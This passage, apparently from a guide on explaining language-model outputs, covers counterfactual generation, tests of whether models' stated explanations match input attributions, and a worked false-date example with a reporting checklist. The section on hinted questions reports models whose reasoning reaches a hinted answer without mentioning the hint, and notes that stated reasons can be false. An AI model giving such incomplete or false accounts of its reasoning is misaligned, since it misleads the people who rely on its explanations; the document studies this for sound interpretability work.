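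Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues extend this to whole texts in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). If nobody recorded the noise, the analyst can sample values consistent with the generated text. The researchers used the method to study changes to the model itself, such as edits to a stored fact, and found that common editing techniques had considerable unwanted side effects.

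But the probabilities alone don't determine the answer to the applicant's question. A program can also draw a single number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the tokens. Suppose "meetings" comes first, then "deadlines", then "payments". With the original prompt, "meetings" covers 0 to 0.04 and "deadlines" covers 0.04 to 0.16. After the change, "meetings" covers 0 to 0.09, so a draw of 0.06 produces "meetings" instead of "deadlines", although the change affected neither token's logit. This can't happen with Gumbel noise, since the totals for these two tokens stay the same. Both programs produce every token with the same probability, but they can differ in what a particular run would have produced after the change.

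An analyst who reports such a result should therefore state how the program draws its tokens. The method also requires the logits for the whole vocabulary, which companies rarely provide.

### The model's own reasons

Asking the model why it gave an answer would be much easier. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the input words that influence an answer also influence the model's explanation of it. Two Llama 3 models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each answer. The researchers scored the input words by their influence on the log-probability of the answer and of each explanation, then compared the rankings. The full collection has over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

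With LIME, the average rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. With a version of Integrated Gradients, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. Explanations of the same answer also varied a lot. For the larger model on one dataset, the worst of the five explanations had an average correlation of 0.05 with LIME and the best had 0.32. Correct answers were no more consistent with their explanations than wrong answers were.

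Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the more consistent explanations. Agreement improved, and the improvement carried over to other datasets but not from one attribution method to the other. So a model can learn to write explanations that are more consistent when measured with LIME but not when measured with Integrated Gradients.

The level of agreement doesn't prove whether a stated reason is true or false. Agreement can be low even when the reason is true, because an explanation can be hundreds of tokens long and its wording depends on many words that had nothing to do with the decision. A false statement such as "The missed payments did not affect my recommendation" may still depend heavily on the word "missed", which would make agreement high. The tests used small models with three and eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current commercial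 systems.

Reasoning that comes before the answer can be incomplete in a different way, by omitting something that influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual because the hint had influenced many small steps. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

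A stated reason is still a useful hypothesis, because the analyst can test it by changing the input it cites. If the model's stated reason for recommending a refusal is two missed payments, the analyst can change the payment record, generate new answers and count how many still recommend a refusal.

### A summary with a false date

Suppose that, according to a company report, a plant closed in May 2021 and the company sold the site in March 2023. A model's summary of the report gives March 2023 as the closing date. An analyst wants to know why the summary has that date instead of May 2021.

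The units are the dated statements in the report, since removing single tokens from a date would produce a different date or none at all. The analyst suspects that the model confused the sale with the closure, and changes the date of the sale to June 2024. As a control, the analyst changes the date of the annual meeting, which should make no difference. A third version removes the instruction to include dates. With 200 summaries for each version, the closing dates might be as follows:

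| Version of the prompt | March 2023 | May 2021 | June 2024 | Another date or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 130 | 0 | 10 |
| New date for the sale | 0 | 132 | 58 | 10 |
| New date for the annual meeting | 57 | 133 | 0 | 10 |
| No instruction to include dates | 6 | 13 | 0 | 181 |

The false date changes with the date of the sale, which is strong evidence that the model took it from the sentence about the sale. The fall from 60 to 57 with the new meeting date could easily be due to chance. Removing the instruction prevents most of the false dates, but it prevents the correct ones just as often, so 32% of the summaries that give one of the two dates are wrong with or without it. The instruction therefore explains why the summary has a closing date at all, and the sentence about the sale explains why that date is March 2023 rather than May 2021.

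The result doesn't explain why the model confused the two events in this summary but not in the 130 that gave the right date, since the prompt was the same. It also doesn't show what happened inside the model. If the false date had appeared nowhere in the report, changing the report's dates might have had no effect, and the analyst could have replaced the company's name to see whether the date came from training. If only one summary in 1,000 had the false date, 200 summaries would probably contain none. With an open model, the analyst could then keep the words "The plant closed in" fixed and compare the probabilities of the two dates, but the comparison would apply only to that wording.

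### What the analyst should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attribution. Applied to the false date, it looks like this:

| Checklist item | False-date case |
|---|---|
| Model and the number explained | The model version, and the share of summaries with each closing date |
| Features and how they are grouped | Dated statements and the instruction |
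| Baseline | The original prompt, with June 2024 as the new date of sale |
| Meaning of an absent feature | A different date, or no instruction |
| Path or sampling of combinations | One change at a time |
| Mathematical properties | None claimed, since there are no additive scores |
| Approximation and randomness | 200 summaries per version, with margins of error |
| Sanity check | The new date for the annual meeting |
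| Faithfulness or stability | The same test with other dates for the sale |
| Known ways the method can fail | Rare errors, and facts from training |

The sanity checks Sarpong and Commey have in mind are stricter. One is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the scores change, which a customer of a commercial service can't do.

The checklist has an item for the number being explained, but none for the alternative in the user's question. An analyst could complete every item for the probability of "March 2023" without mentioning May 2021. The checklist also has no item for whether the model's earlier text and reasoning were held fixed or could change, although this can determine which words seem important. The item on randomness covers the attribution method's sampling, so a report on generated text should add the temperature and other settings that control the model's sampling.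 Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal and list language models as an open problem, in part because it's unclear what counts as the prediction.

A study of content also needs a rule for deciding which answers count as the same. Dates are easy to compare, but judging whether an answer recommends a refusal often takes a person or a second model, and both make mistakes. If the judge misses 10% of the answers that recommend a refusal and wrongly counts 10% of the others, a fall in the share of such answers from 30% to zero will be measured as a fall from 34% to 10%.

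Finally, the analyst should say how far the claim extends. The table supports a claim about one report, one model and one replacement date. To claim that the model generally confuses closures with sales, the analyst would have to repeat the test on many reports, with the two events in different orders and at different distances from each other.
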